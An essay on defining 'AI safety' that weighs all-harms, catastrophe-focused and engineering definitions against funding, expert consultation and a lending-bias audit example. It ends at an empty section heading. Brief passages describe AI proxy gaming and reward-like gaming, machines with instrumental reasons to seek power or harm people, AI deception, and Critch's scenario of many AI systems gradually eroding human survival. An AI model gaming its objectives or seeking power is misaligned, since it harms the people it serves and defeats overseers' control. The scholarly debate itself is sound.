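# How to define AI safety: shared moral ground, research practice and a distinct focus

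## The term "AI safety" and what a definition of it must do

AI safety is a field of research and practice that deals with harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field study how AI systems fail, theorise about machines more capable than humans, and propose laws and standards. They disagree about what the field covers. Some use the name for all work to prevent harm from AI. Others reserve it for work to prevent catastrophes, or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that makes aircraft and power stations safe.

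Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide who gets a loan, and an outside audit finds that the model turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than other applicants with the same finances. Researchers differ on whether such an audit is AI safety research. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, say that work on algorithmic bias "clearly belongs" to the field on the definition they favour, and they regret that people in the field often treat it as marginal. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, list biased loan decisions among the things that "safety" came to cover only as its meaning expanded. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that formed around existential risk and note that commentators often set it against the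 "AI ethics" researchers who work on present-day harms. On that description, the audit would count as AI ethics rather than AI safety.

The disagreement goes back to at least 2018. In *AI and safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2018) quoted a researcher who counted "undesirable model bias" among short-term safety risks. Ladkin commented that "AI safety" might have nothing to do with safety as engineers conceive it.

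### Safe systems and the field of AI safety

The audit raises two questions that people often confuse: whether the bank's model is safe, and whether the audit belongs to the field of AI safety.

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, though theories differ on the baseline and on whose interests count. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers can rarely eliminate risk, so on the definition Fearnley and Habli take from safety science, a system is safe when the risk of harm it poses is acceptable. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the system's use and setting, and on a value judgement about how much risk to tolerate. Safety science also counts only injury to health, damage to property and damage to the environment as harms. A refused loan is not directly any of these. Existential risk, the most severe kind, is the risk of human extinction or, on wider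 definitions, of permanently losing humanity's future potential. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) includes any outcome at least comparable to extinction in moral significance.

None of this settles which research belongs to AI safety. The audit is the same piece of research whether it finds the bank's model safe or unsafe. A mechanic who replaces worn brakes makes a car safer without doing research in road safety. And someone may think a biased lending model is unsafe yet want banking regulators and fairness researchers to deal with it. Fearnley and Habli pass over this gap when they say that earlier papers defend a definition of safety and "thereby" settle which research falls under it. That inference needs a further premise, that the field studies whatever makes AI systems unsafe and nothing else. People who reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophes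 would reject that premise.

### Reporting a use, fixing one, and arguing for one

Definitions of AI safety also differ in purpose. Some report how people use the term, as a dictionary does, and evidence about usage can prove them wrong. Fearnley and Habli take this approach when they trace how the meaning of "safety" has expanded and decline to say whether the change is progress.

A stipulative definition fixes how a term is used for a particular purpose. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) deals with "existential safety" and openly neglects "many non-existential safety and social issues". In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) needed a rule for sorting thousands of papers, so they excluded from AI safety any work tied to one application, such as AI for electrical grids. A study of bias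 in bank lending would presumably be excluded too, whether or not one considers bias a safety issue. Readers can criticize a stipulative definition as unclear or unhelpful for its purpose, but they can't refute it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for how the term "AI safety" should be used. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering, which Herman Cappelen, whom they quote, describes as "assessing and improving our representational devices". It involves asking what purposes a concept should serve and revising the concept to serve them better. They say the concept of AI safety should explain what unites the research that everyone already counts as AI safety, and should help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. They think a concept affects harm indirectly, through decisions about which projects to prioritise and whose advice to take. Unlike with a report of usage, a critic can accept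 the reasoning but reject the purposes, or can object that the revised concept is no longer about the same topic, a danger that Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge.

Reporting how people use a term is difficult because what they say it means may differ from the rule they follow when they apply it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow two terms for this from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. The manifest concept is the one people take themselves to be using, and the operative concept is the one that guides their judgements. Suppose a foundation's staff tell applicants that AI safety covers every harm from AI, but reject every bias audit as off topic. Their manifest concept is broader than their operative one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think much of the field is in this position.

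They may be right, but choices are hard to interpret as evidence. A charity that pays only for malaria research can still consider cancer research part of medicine. Similarly, the foundation's staff might reject the audit because other funders already support such work, or because they expect it to do less good for the money. Their rejection shows where they draw the boundary of the field only if they say the audit is out of scope, rather than a low priority within the field.

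### How the use of the term changed

Concern about the safety of advanced AI is older than the term "AI safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with the aim of building safe advanced AI, and Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. According to Burden and colleagues, both men were reasoning about superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI". It is unclear who first used the term "AI safety". The Lifeboat Foundation's award notice, *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025), credits it to a 2011 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on "artificial intelligence safety engineering", but this is weak evidence because the foundation was praising its own prizewinner. There is less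 doubt about the field's early subject. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces the field to concerns, prominent from the mid-2000s, about keeping hypothetical superintelligent systems beneficial to humanity.

Around the mid-2010s, the term expanded to include existing machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, was about accidents in machine-learning systems. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) collected reported failures of working AI systems and extrapolated from them to future general AI, using "safety" for both.

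Accounts differ on why the term broadened. One explanation, from inside the community that worries about human extinction, is that its members wanted legitimacy, and a field that also kept self-driving cars from crashing sounded more respectable than one devoted to extinction alone. That is a participant's reading of motives, and other histories give different explanations. Burden and colleagues credit the attention that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* attracted, together with the rise of deep learning, which drew researchers who had mostly theorised into empirical work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents the 2016 agenda as the older philosophical worry in technical form, which would mean the agenda restated that worry more than it diluted it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) links the field's growth to the adoption of AI in practice.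 It explains a later expansion into governance and system safety as a response to critics who found the field ideologically closed and too focused on technology.

These histories support the chronology in which AI safety began with superintelligence and later broadened. They do not show whether the motive was respectability, since researchers can want both respectability and real systems to test.

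Fearnley and Habli give the opposite history. They start from safety science, with its concern for injuries and damaged property, and describe existential risk and systemic injustice as later additions. In their view, the meaning expanded because AI systems can do kinds of harm that older machines could not. This account conflicts with the other less than it seems to, because they trace the word "safety" as engineers apply it to systems, which began with injuries, while the community that took "AI safety" as its name began with superintelligence. They also chose their starting point, and defend it partly on the practical ground that safety science offers a clear baseline meaning.

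The wider use never replaced the older one. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still found the field's broader social inquiry "limited to catastrophic risk evaluation". Some researchers concerned with extinction adopted "existential safety" as a separate label, apparently because "AI safety" no longer referred specifically to their subject.

The dispute reached governments in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A discussion paper for the summit, which Fearnley and Habli cite, covered bias and disruption to labour markets alongside misuse and loss of control. In a speech timed to coincide with the event, US Vice President Kamala Harris called on governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", as Chen (2023) reports in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*. Critics faulted the summit for opposite reasons. A post on the academic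 blog Crooked Timber objected that its idea of safety excluded people who lost state benefits through faulty systems and refugees who lost asylum claims through mistranslated testimony. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for the ethics of AI, objected that the summit's declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Both objections can be fair, because if the blog is right about the organisers' motives, they professed a broad concept of safety while working with a narrow one.

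People still use the term in different ways. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* points out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, under AI safety. The British government, by contrast, has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Many people in the field still say "AI safety" as shorthand for work on existential risk. Chen takes up a suggestion by Ahmed and colleagues that AI safety is a community rather than a concept. That description fits much of the history, but it is little help to an official who has to choose between two applications for AI safety funding and needs a way to judge whether each project qualifies.

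### Three demands on a definition

Such a test has to meet three demands. The first is shared endorsement, which means that people with different moral views should be able to accept the definition. Otherwise, arguments about what to fund under the name become arguments about whose ethics is correct. Fearnley and Habli report this problem among researchers who work on safe AI but do not want to align themselves with movements such as longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. The second is fit with practice. The definition should match the research that people do under the name, because a definition that leaves out most of that research describes a different field. The third is distinct focus. The definition should mark out something more specific than keeping products from hurting their users, because product law and ordinary testing already cover that.

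The lending audit shows how these demands conflict. A definition broad enough to include the audit gives people who worry mainly about discrimination a reason to accept the term, but it also covers much of what a bank's compliance department already does. The journalist Reed Albergotti, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, complains that the term now "lumps nearly every potential downside of software automation into a single linguistic bucket". He asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency taking on discrimination and layoffs as well. A definition limited to catastrophes avoids this problem, but it excludes the harm the auditors found. It may also exclude engineers who study failures in today's models and have always called that work safety research.

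Broadening the definition of AI safety can sacrifice focus without gaining the support it was meant to attract. Chen sides with those who care about present harms, yet he rejects the broad definition because he fears that talk of safety turns complaints about surveillance and the decline of worker power into a routine of audits and reporting requirements. A narrow definition could also attract more support than its critics expect, since human extinction matters under most moral views.

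### What depends on the boundary

Funding is the most obvious thing at stake in how AI safety is defined. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a continuing struggle between the AI safety and AI ethics communities over funding and public attention, in which each polices who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through his FTX Future Fund. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the grants strengthened the communities focused on existential risk and their influence on how outsiders think about AI. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but those communities continued.

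Conference reviewers usually decide what belongs to an academic field, but AI safety has largely lacked that mechanism. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that the field had workshops and panels at the big machine-learning conferences but no independent conference of its own. Five years later, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. So when they compared AI ethics with AI safety, they took 1,770 ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences, but had to assemble 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset and from the output of 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers. If the bank's auditors had published at one of the two ethics conferences, their paper would have been counted as ethics without anyone checking whether it concerned safety.

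Researchers worried about existential risk have built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says this ecosystem has shed academia's burdens and perhaps some of its strengths. In such a setting, funders and laboratory managers make many of the judgments about research that reviewers make elsewhere.

The boundary also affects whom governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that it helps determine which researchers count as experts and who takes part in political discussion, and Ahmed and colleagues report that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to the existential-risk community for solutions. The researchers who did the lending audit have a claim to a place at a government summit on AI safety if their work counts as AI safety research. Otherwise, officials can leave them out without having to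 decide that discrimination matters less.

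## The view that AI safety covers all harms from AI

The lending audit is AI safety research under the broadest of the main definitions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Philosophical Studies* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. A more descriptive name is the all-harms definition, because it sets no minimum severity and treats harm from current and future systems alike.

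Because the definition includes the word "development", it covers harms that happen before anyone uses a system, such as the environmental damage from training it or the treatment of workers who process the data. It also allows any method. A machine-learning researcher who filters bomb-making instructions out of training data is doing AI safety, and so is a philosopher who asks whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.

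Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the all-harms definition against two narrower ones. The catastrophic-harm definition limits AI safety to preventing catastrophes, above all from future systems, and the engineering definition limits it to the methods of safety engineering. They also find a narrower idea of the field in sources that seem to share their definition. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes the field as "particularly concerned" with existential risks.

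### Calls for breadth in 2023

Policy researchers had argued for a broad definition two years earlier, while the British government was preparing the Bletchley Park summit. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, urged ministers to adopt an "expansive" definition of safety. It expected the same public institutions to deal with well-documented harms and supposed existential ones. Its example was a rule requiring developers to report on their models, including their training data and internal audit results. Officials could use such reports to investigate many different harms.

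Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, published by the same institute, sorted the harms into four types:

- Accidental harms occur when a system fails or behaves unexpectedly, as when a self-driving car crashes or a hiring tool discriminates.
- Misuse harms occur when someone uses a system maliciously, for example to generate misinformation.
- Supply chain harms come from the making of AI, and include poor labour practices, environmental damage and the improper use of personal data.
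- Structural harms arise when AI changes social, political or economic systems, for example by concentrating a market in a few companies.

The harm from the bank's lending model would be accidental, like the car crash. Some harms fit more than one type. A fabricated news story is a case of misuse, but Davies and Birtwistle count the combined effect of many such stories on democratic institutions as structural harm.

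Davies and Birtwistle argued that a definition built around extreme risks would leave every existing AI system outside international governance. They also compared AI with medicines, air travel and food, where they thought "safety" already protects a range of values, including the affordability of food. The food example weakens their case, because food safety inspectors look for contamination, while governments usually treat the price of food as economic policy. They were also writing about what a government regime should cover, and a regime need not correspond to a single research field, just as a transport ministry deals with both bridge design and bus fares.

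The political philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, made a related argument in *Science* in 2023. In a passage that Fearnley and Habli quote, they wrote that people use unrestrained advanced digital technologies to gain money and influence, which harms human rights, social justice and democracy. They concluded that making AI safe also requires addressing the risks to those values. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes the article as a case against a narrow technical approach. They preferred a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

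Harding and Kirk-Giannini place their proposals in this tradition. They add a rule for deciding which projects belong to the field, and they defend it against the alternatives.

### What the definition leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that even a definition this wide does not cover everything that people find objectionable about AI, because a good deal of moral and political research on AI does not aim to reduce harm.

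They start with work on power and legitimacy. A political philosopher may ask what gives a private company the right to decide which posts millions of people see. That question remains even if the company decides well and nobody is worse off.

Transparency can also matter apart from its effects. Some philosophers think people are entitled to an explanation of decisions about them. Research on algorithmic recourse develops ways to tell a rejected loan applicant what would have changed the result, such as a slightly higher income. This information may help her understand or contest the decision even if it doesn't show engineers how to improve the model.

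Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly leave accountability out of AI safety. Proposals to hold companies accountable may prevent some harm, but they think the main aim is justice for people whom AI has already harmed. They also leave out research on how AI could help people flourish, for instance by making new forms of political representation possible.

Under these rules, whether the lending audit counts as AI safety research depends on the auditors' aims. It counts if they hope the bank will correct its model. If they are only collecting evidence so that rejected applicants can claim compensation, their aim is justice and the audit falls outside the field. An audit with both aims counts, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow one project to belong to several fields.

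The exclusions show that the definition is not trivial, but it is hard to say exactly where they begin. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count the private concentration of power as an AI safety topic, yet they exclude much research on power. They can reconcile the two because most AI safety research, they say, assumes that some outcome is harmful and that researchers could recognize it, and then looks for ways to prevent it. Research on how to stop AI from concentrating power would therefore qualify, but research on whether such power is legitimate would not.

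This creates a difficulty for algorithmic bias, one of the main topics Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to include. They acknowledge that researchers dispute whether anyone can measure fairness in AI, and that this dispute bears on whether fairness research could ever count as harm reduction. If fairness cannot be measured, some of the work the definition was meant to include may fall outside it.

What counts as AI safety on this view also depends on one's theory of harm. If people have an interest in not living under unaccountable power, such power harms them even when those who hold it behave well, and research on legitimacy could count as AI safety. Moral views differ on whether people have that interest.

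### Aims and effects

Under this definition, whether a project belongs to the field depends on its aim, whatever it achieves. This makes sense for a field of research. A drug trial is still medical research if the drug fails, and a funder has to classify a proposal before anyone knows the results. But the definition has awkward consequences when a project's aim and effect differ.

Alignment is the effort to get AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Inchul Yum argues that progress on alignment is likely to make the world less safe overall, because a system that is easier to align is also easier for malicious people to control. Kirk-Giannini responds to Yum in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* and doubts this conclusion. If Yum were right, however, alignment research would still be AI safety research because of its aim, even though it increased the harm that the field exists to reduce.

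A project can also reduce harm without aiming to. Suppose engineers shrink a language model to run on a phone, and their only goal is to sell more phones. The smaller model might use less energy and keep personal data off the company's servers, which would reduce environmental and privacy harms. The project would not be AI safety research, because the engineers weren't trying to reduce harm.

These cases complicate Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that their concept would help reduce harm. They want the field to prioritize projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent. The phone project might rank very high by that standard and still not belong to the field. Classifying projects by their actual effects would be worse, since nobody could tell which ones belonged until years later. It would be better to require both the aim of reducing harm and a reasonable prospect of doing so. The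 definition would then exclude well-meant projects that no informed person expects to work, while covering every kind of harm. It would still exclude the phone project, but funders can support useful work without calling it AI safety.

### What unites the research

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's explanatory argument starts from the variety of existing AI safety research. The field includes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, and technical work on anomaly detection, which identifies inputs outside the range a system can handle. These projects share no method and little subject matter. On the all-harms definition, they belong together because both aim to prevent harm from AI.

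Proponents of the broad view argue that the catastrophic-harm definition fits the field's technical work poorly. Most of that work involves experiments on existing models. Researchers study how to make models resist hostile inputs, how to train them on human preferences, and how to interpret their internal workings. These methods apply to minor harms as well as catastrophes. Proponents therefore think that tying the field to future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude much of its standard research.

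They add that minor and catastrophic harms often have the same causes. For example, the text in a language model's training data leads it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs. Some catastrophes would also be larger versions of familiar problems. AI might permanently deprive people of political power by undermining democratic processes, and researchers who study social harms already know a good deal about how AI can distort those processes.

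They object that the engineering definition excludes some of the field's central theoretical questions, such as whether intelligent machines would have instrumental reasons to harm people, meaning that doing so would help the machines achieve some other goal. Engineering methods are not the best way to answer that question.

They conclude from these comparisons that any narrower definition than theirs would hide connections between research programmes, and that any broader one would include projects that do not aim to reduce harm from AI. They find it hard to see what all the projects under a broader definition would have in common.

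Researchers can experiment on today's models to prevent a future catastrophe, much as cancer researchers experiment on mice to treat people. This weakens the argument against the catastrophic-harm definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate this reply and point out that such researchers have to assume that lessons from present systems will carry over to future ones. Two papers could then report similar experiments, and only the one that linked its results to future systems would count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think mostly people who already accept the definition would make that link, so requiring it would keep others out.

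But any definition that refers to aims, including the all-harms one, will sometimes separate similar papers. Two teams might run the same experiment on the inner workings of a model, one to prevent harm and the other out of scientific curiosity. Under such a definition, only the first team would be doing AI safety. The all-harms definition has an advantage here because most teams can honestly name some harm that their work might reduce, while fewer can name a catastrophe.

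Another problem is that the appeal to shared causes supports an even wider field than the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose. A lending model may discriminate because it learned from the decisions of loan officers who discriminated. Research on the model is then closely connected to research on the officers, which nobody calls AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stop at AI because AI safety is the concept they set out to define. That is reasonable, but it means that shared causes do not determine the field's boundary. Someone can accept the connections they describe and still prefer a narrower field, just as doctors recognise that smoking causes both heart disease and cancer but keep cardiology separate from oncology.

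### Three imagined research communities

In their practical argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary versions of the AI safety community. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much harm from AI it expects them to prevent, and policymakers consult experts according to how much they know about preventing such harm. The Catastrophic Scenario works the same way, except that only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. In the Engineering Scenario, all harms count, but projects must use recognisable engineering methods and experts must be engineers.

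Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the community in the Safe Scenario to prevent the most harm. The communities in the other scenarios automatically give low priority to some useful projects and leave some knowledgeable people out of political discussions. Part of this reasoning is close to arithmetic. If a community can fund ten projects and knows how much harm each possible project would prevent, the best ten on the full list will prevent at least as much harm as the best ten on any shorter list drawn from it. They conclude that any way of setting priorities or choosing experts other than the Safe Scenario's is likely to reduce harm less effectively.

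They also give reasons that do not depend on a perfect ranking. Technical work is much easier to do, and to assess, on systems that already exist. People with wider expertise may have new ideas about every kind of risk, including catastrophic risk. A narrow definition could also make it easier for a developer to profess concern about future catastrophes while opposing rules on its current products. Under the engineering definition, it could ignore theoretical work on AI systems that act independently, a danger that they say has no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

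Someone worried about extinction may fear that catastrophic risks would lose priority in the Safe Scenario. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority. If it reduces harm more effectively than other work, it would still be prioritised. If it does not, a community that favoured it anyway would be less safe than one that did not. They suspect that work on catastrophes is not more effective, but their argument does not depend on this.

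The reply works for a community that ranks projects accurately. Real funding panels make mistakes, so a wider choice can lead to worse results. Suppose a funder can pay for only one project. A bias audit would prevent 6 units of harm and a project on catastrophic risk would prevent 10, but the panel overrates work with quick, measurable results and scores the audit at 12. The funder chooses the audit and prevents 6 units. If it had considered only projects on catastrophic risk, it would have prevented 10. But if the true values were reversed, the same restriction would reduce the harm prevented from 10 units to 6.

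It is unclear which mistake is more likely. Panels might favour work on existing systems because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves remark, it is easier to assess. They might also err in the other direction, because even a tiny, poorly supported probability of extinction can produce an enormous estimate of expected harm.

More basically, the definition includes no method for ranking projects. A community could accept that AI safety covers all harms and still distribute its money according to fashion or personal connections. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument supports their definition only to the extent that the Safe Scenario shows what the definition would look like in practice. The scenarios give a good reason to rank projects by their merits, but a weaker reason to think that changing what people mean by "AI safety" would lead them to do so.

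### One field or several

The three scenarios also leave out people who work on harm from AI but don't call their work AI safety. If the AI safety community concentrated on catastrophes, AI ethics researchers could continue to study bias with their own conferences and funders. The amount of harm that research prevents depends on the total work across all these fields, so a problem that is a low priority in one field need not be a low priority in the others.

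Harding and Kirk-Giannini can reply that the name also affects whom governments consult. If officials invite only people with "AI safety" in their job titles, who can use the name matters a great deal. But the officials would be partly at fault, and they could solve the problem by inviting both communities.

Specialised fields may also do better work. Fearnley and Habli discuss Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper but do not set out to rebut it. They suggest that even imperfect distinctions between fields can help people assign responsibilities, choose suitable methods and organise research. They also cite Ren and colleagues' warning that treating safety as interchangeable with other good properties makes it harder to decide what safety tests should measure. Companies can then exploit a loose definition as well as a narrow one, at worst by presenting general improvements in a model's abilities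 as progress on safety.

Fearnley and Habli also argue that a broad definition encourages people who manage risk to consider how different harms interact, and puts pressure on developers to specify which harms they mean when they claim that a system is acceptably safe. But both benefits concern assessing a particular system, and a developer can assess a system for many kinds of harm by consulting specialists from several fields.

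The existing AI safety community provides some evidence about specialisation. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, Shazeda Ahmed described the community's close ties to effective altruism, longtermism and the rationalist movement. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, an account by the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, reports that she argued this common outlook had made the community very effective at building a field and spreading information. The account adds that such uniformity risks excluding people outside the group. A merged field would probably lose some of that effectiveness, but might gain from the knowledge of people the existing community excludes.

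The workshop brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, and it also showed what the two groups can learn from each other (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Dylan Hadfield-Menell discussed proxy gaming, in which an AI system scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal and neglects the goal itself. Safety researchers use formal arguments about this problem to explain why advanced AI could be dangerous, and Hadfield-Menell showed that the same arguments support giving more people a say in how AI is built. Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic presented an experiment in which a model fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public did modestly better on tests of bias than one trained on principles written by researchers.

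These examples support Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that work on different harms is connected, but the communities that cooperated remained separate. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, proposing ways to bring sociotechnical methods into work on the harms and benefits of current and future systems. Kirk-Giannini was one of its fourteen authors. Researchers can pursue such an agenda without agreeing on the boundaries of the field.

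Harding and Kirk-Giannini want closer integration of research on social and catastrophic harms than occasional cooperation would bring. They recommend that both kinds of research appear at the same conferences and in the same publications, and that the community create new ones if the existing ones can't accommodate both. They want people who work on toxic output from language models to follow research on the models' inner workings, and people who study deception by AI to draw on social research about misinformation. They say that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should be open to projects that aren't framed as reducing catastrophic or existential risk.

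Not all of this follows from the definition. Medicine is one field, yet psychiatrists and surgeons have their own journals and hospital departments. AI safety could cover every harm from AI and still have specialised branches. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to a branch that worked as a separate discipline, since they argue against any field devoted only to existential risk from advanced AI, whatever its name. But whether a company should merge its teams depends on how much their work overlaps and how much expertise they would lose. A team that tests for biased loan decisions and one that tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon may share some tools but need very different knowledge.

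The advice to funders is easier to accept, because they would only have to consider each project on its merits. A foundation could support the lending audit and a study of catastrophic risk in the same year, and the two groups of researchers could keep publishing in different places.

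## The view that AI safety is about catastrophe

Under the catastrophic-harm definition, the lending audit belongs to a field other than AI safety. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky using almost the same example. Yudkowsky asks for one name for the project of keeping AI from killing everyone and another for the project of getting banks' AI systems to lend fairly. He says that extinction and bias are different risks and that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently".

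This argument supports having two names but leaves open which project should keep the name "AI safety". Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who also worries about extinction, would use it for the broader project. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) uses "AI safety" for getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, from car crashes to the dangers of superintelligence, and "AI existential safety" for preventing extinction and comparable outcomes. Someone can therefore accept every argument for treating catastrophe separately and still reject the catastrophic-harm definition.

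### Why treat catastrophe separately

One argument for this view is the scale of the possible harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight million expected deaths, without counting future generations. No plausible error in bank lending would do nearly as much harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which Critch wrote with David Krueger, points out that extinction would also deprive humanity of every benefit AI might have brought.

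The multiplication is only as reliable as its estimate of the probability of extinction, and there are no past human extinctions on which to base that estimate. As Critch says in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, "Extinction has never been present or else we wouldn't be having this conversation." People who think the probability is negligible will not find the argument from scale persuasive.

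Those who take the probability seriously also doubt that society will deal with the danger by default. *ARCHES* quotes Jason Matheny's 2007 argument that extinction risks are market failures because a person who pays to reduce them gets no perceptible benefit. He adds that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration. A biased lending model, by contrast, has identifiable victims who can complain, sue or go to a newspaper.

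Another argument is that catastrophes need different methods. In the interview, Critch says that "safety" usually means minimising acute risks, such as car crashes, in which something bad happens at a particular place and time. Humanity's destruction might take years and involve many AI systems that each do what their owners want. He compares this with pollution. A driver gets to work quickly and spreads the harm so thinly over everyone else that she has little reason to stop. Businesses run by AI could similarly change conditions that people need to survive but machines do not. Making each system more obedient to its owner would not prevent this, so Critch thinks the problem resembles ethics as much as safety. He describes ethics as principles that let many agents work together without spoiling things for one another.

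*ARCHES* warns that a safety technique that works on today's systems but fails on more capable ones could create a false sense of security. This gives researchers a reason to study which techniques will keep working on more capable AI, which matters less to a company that only needs its current product to work.

A third consideration is neglect. Companies have commercial reasons to make products that are reliable and do what customers want. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he saw no chance of Uber, Google or Amazon ignoring reliability. He expected them to neglect problems that are hard and unprofitable, such as getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate across national borders. No one company is responsible for that, and he thought failures of this kind were the most likely to kill people.

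In his 2020 post, Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they would help existential safety and for how neglected they were. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Half of them appear below.

| Research area | Help to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (coping with unfamiliar conditions) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
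| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability (understanding how models work inside) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Fairness, the subject of the lending audit, scores far above robustness, which most people would call a core topic of AI safety. Critch reasoned that fairness research shows companies can meet a public demand about how AI affects society. That makes it harder for them to dismiss such demands as impossible and strengthens the case for governing AI at all. He expected progress on robustness mainly to help companies release more AI sooner.

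Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed this in the comments under Critch's post. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so better methods only bring the release date forward. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. In that case, better methods would make the released systems more reliable too. He also defended alignment research, arguing that developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to build powerful systems that do things nobody wants.

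Both men want to prevent catastrophe, but they disagree about which ordinary research topics help. If AI safety means research that aims to prevent catastrophe, work on any topic in the table could qualify. If it means only research that is likely to help prevent catastrophe, people will have to settle disputes like this one before they can say what the field contains.

### What a shared name does

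Advocates of a separate name also fear that a shared one lets attention shift to easier problems. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch says that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 research agenda on accidents, would make perfect sense even to someone who found existential risk ridiculous, who could read it as a paper about household robots that knock over vases. Critch considers this a strength, because people can accept the agenda whatever they think about extinction. But a laboratory could also work through the whole agenda without considering extinction.

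Critch says that when "AI safety" broadened in the mid-2010s, people worried about extinction were using it as a euphemism, because computer scientists were not used to discussing how their work might go wrong. By 2020 the euphemism was causing confusion. Critch had often heard people say that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety", a claim that, taken literally, makes little sense. The separate label "existential safety" was meant to avoid this confusion.

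Yudkowsky has a more hostile explanation for the drift. He told Albergotti that most people in the field of AI bias scorn extinction risk, and guessed that they are broadening every term for anti-extinction work to kill it. He offered no evidence for this motive. Critch says the people worried about extinction chose the broad term themselves because it made their subject easier to raise.

The agency in Albergotti's workplace comparison is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects US workers from physical harm. He also argues, more practically, that no agency or profession can deal with every possible effect of AI, and that the people who keep criminals from making bioweapons probably shouldn't also be responsible for ethnic diversity in AI-generated images. Combining the two would also draw work on catastrophic risk into partisan arguments. Someone who attended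 a meeting of a White House advisory committee on AI told him of a fear that "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI".

The comparison with OSHA supports a division of labour, since another federal agency already deals with discrimination at work. It gives much less support for limiting AI safety to catastrophe, because OSHA mostly deals with injuries such as crushed hands and falls from ladders. A field modelled on OSHA would leave out the lending audit but include a warehouse robot that breaks one worker's arm. That scope is closer to the engineering definition than to Yudkowsky's.

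Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti that people should simply name their concern, such as deepfakes or open-source models. His advice would avoid much of the confusion, but a funder would still have to decide what an AI safety programme should cover.

### Which catastrophes count

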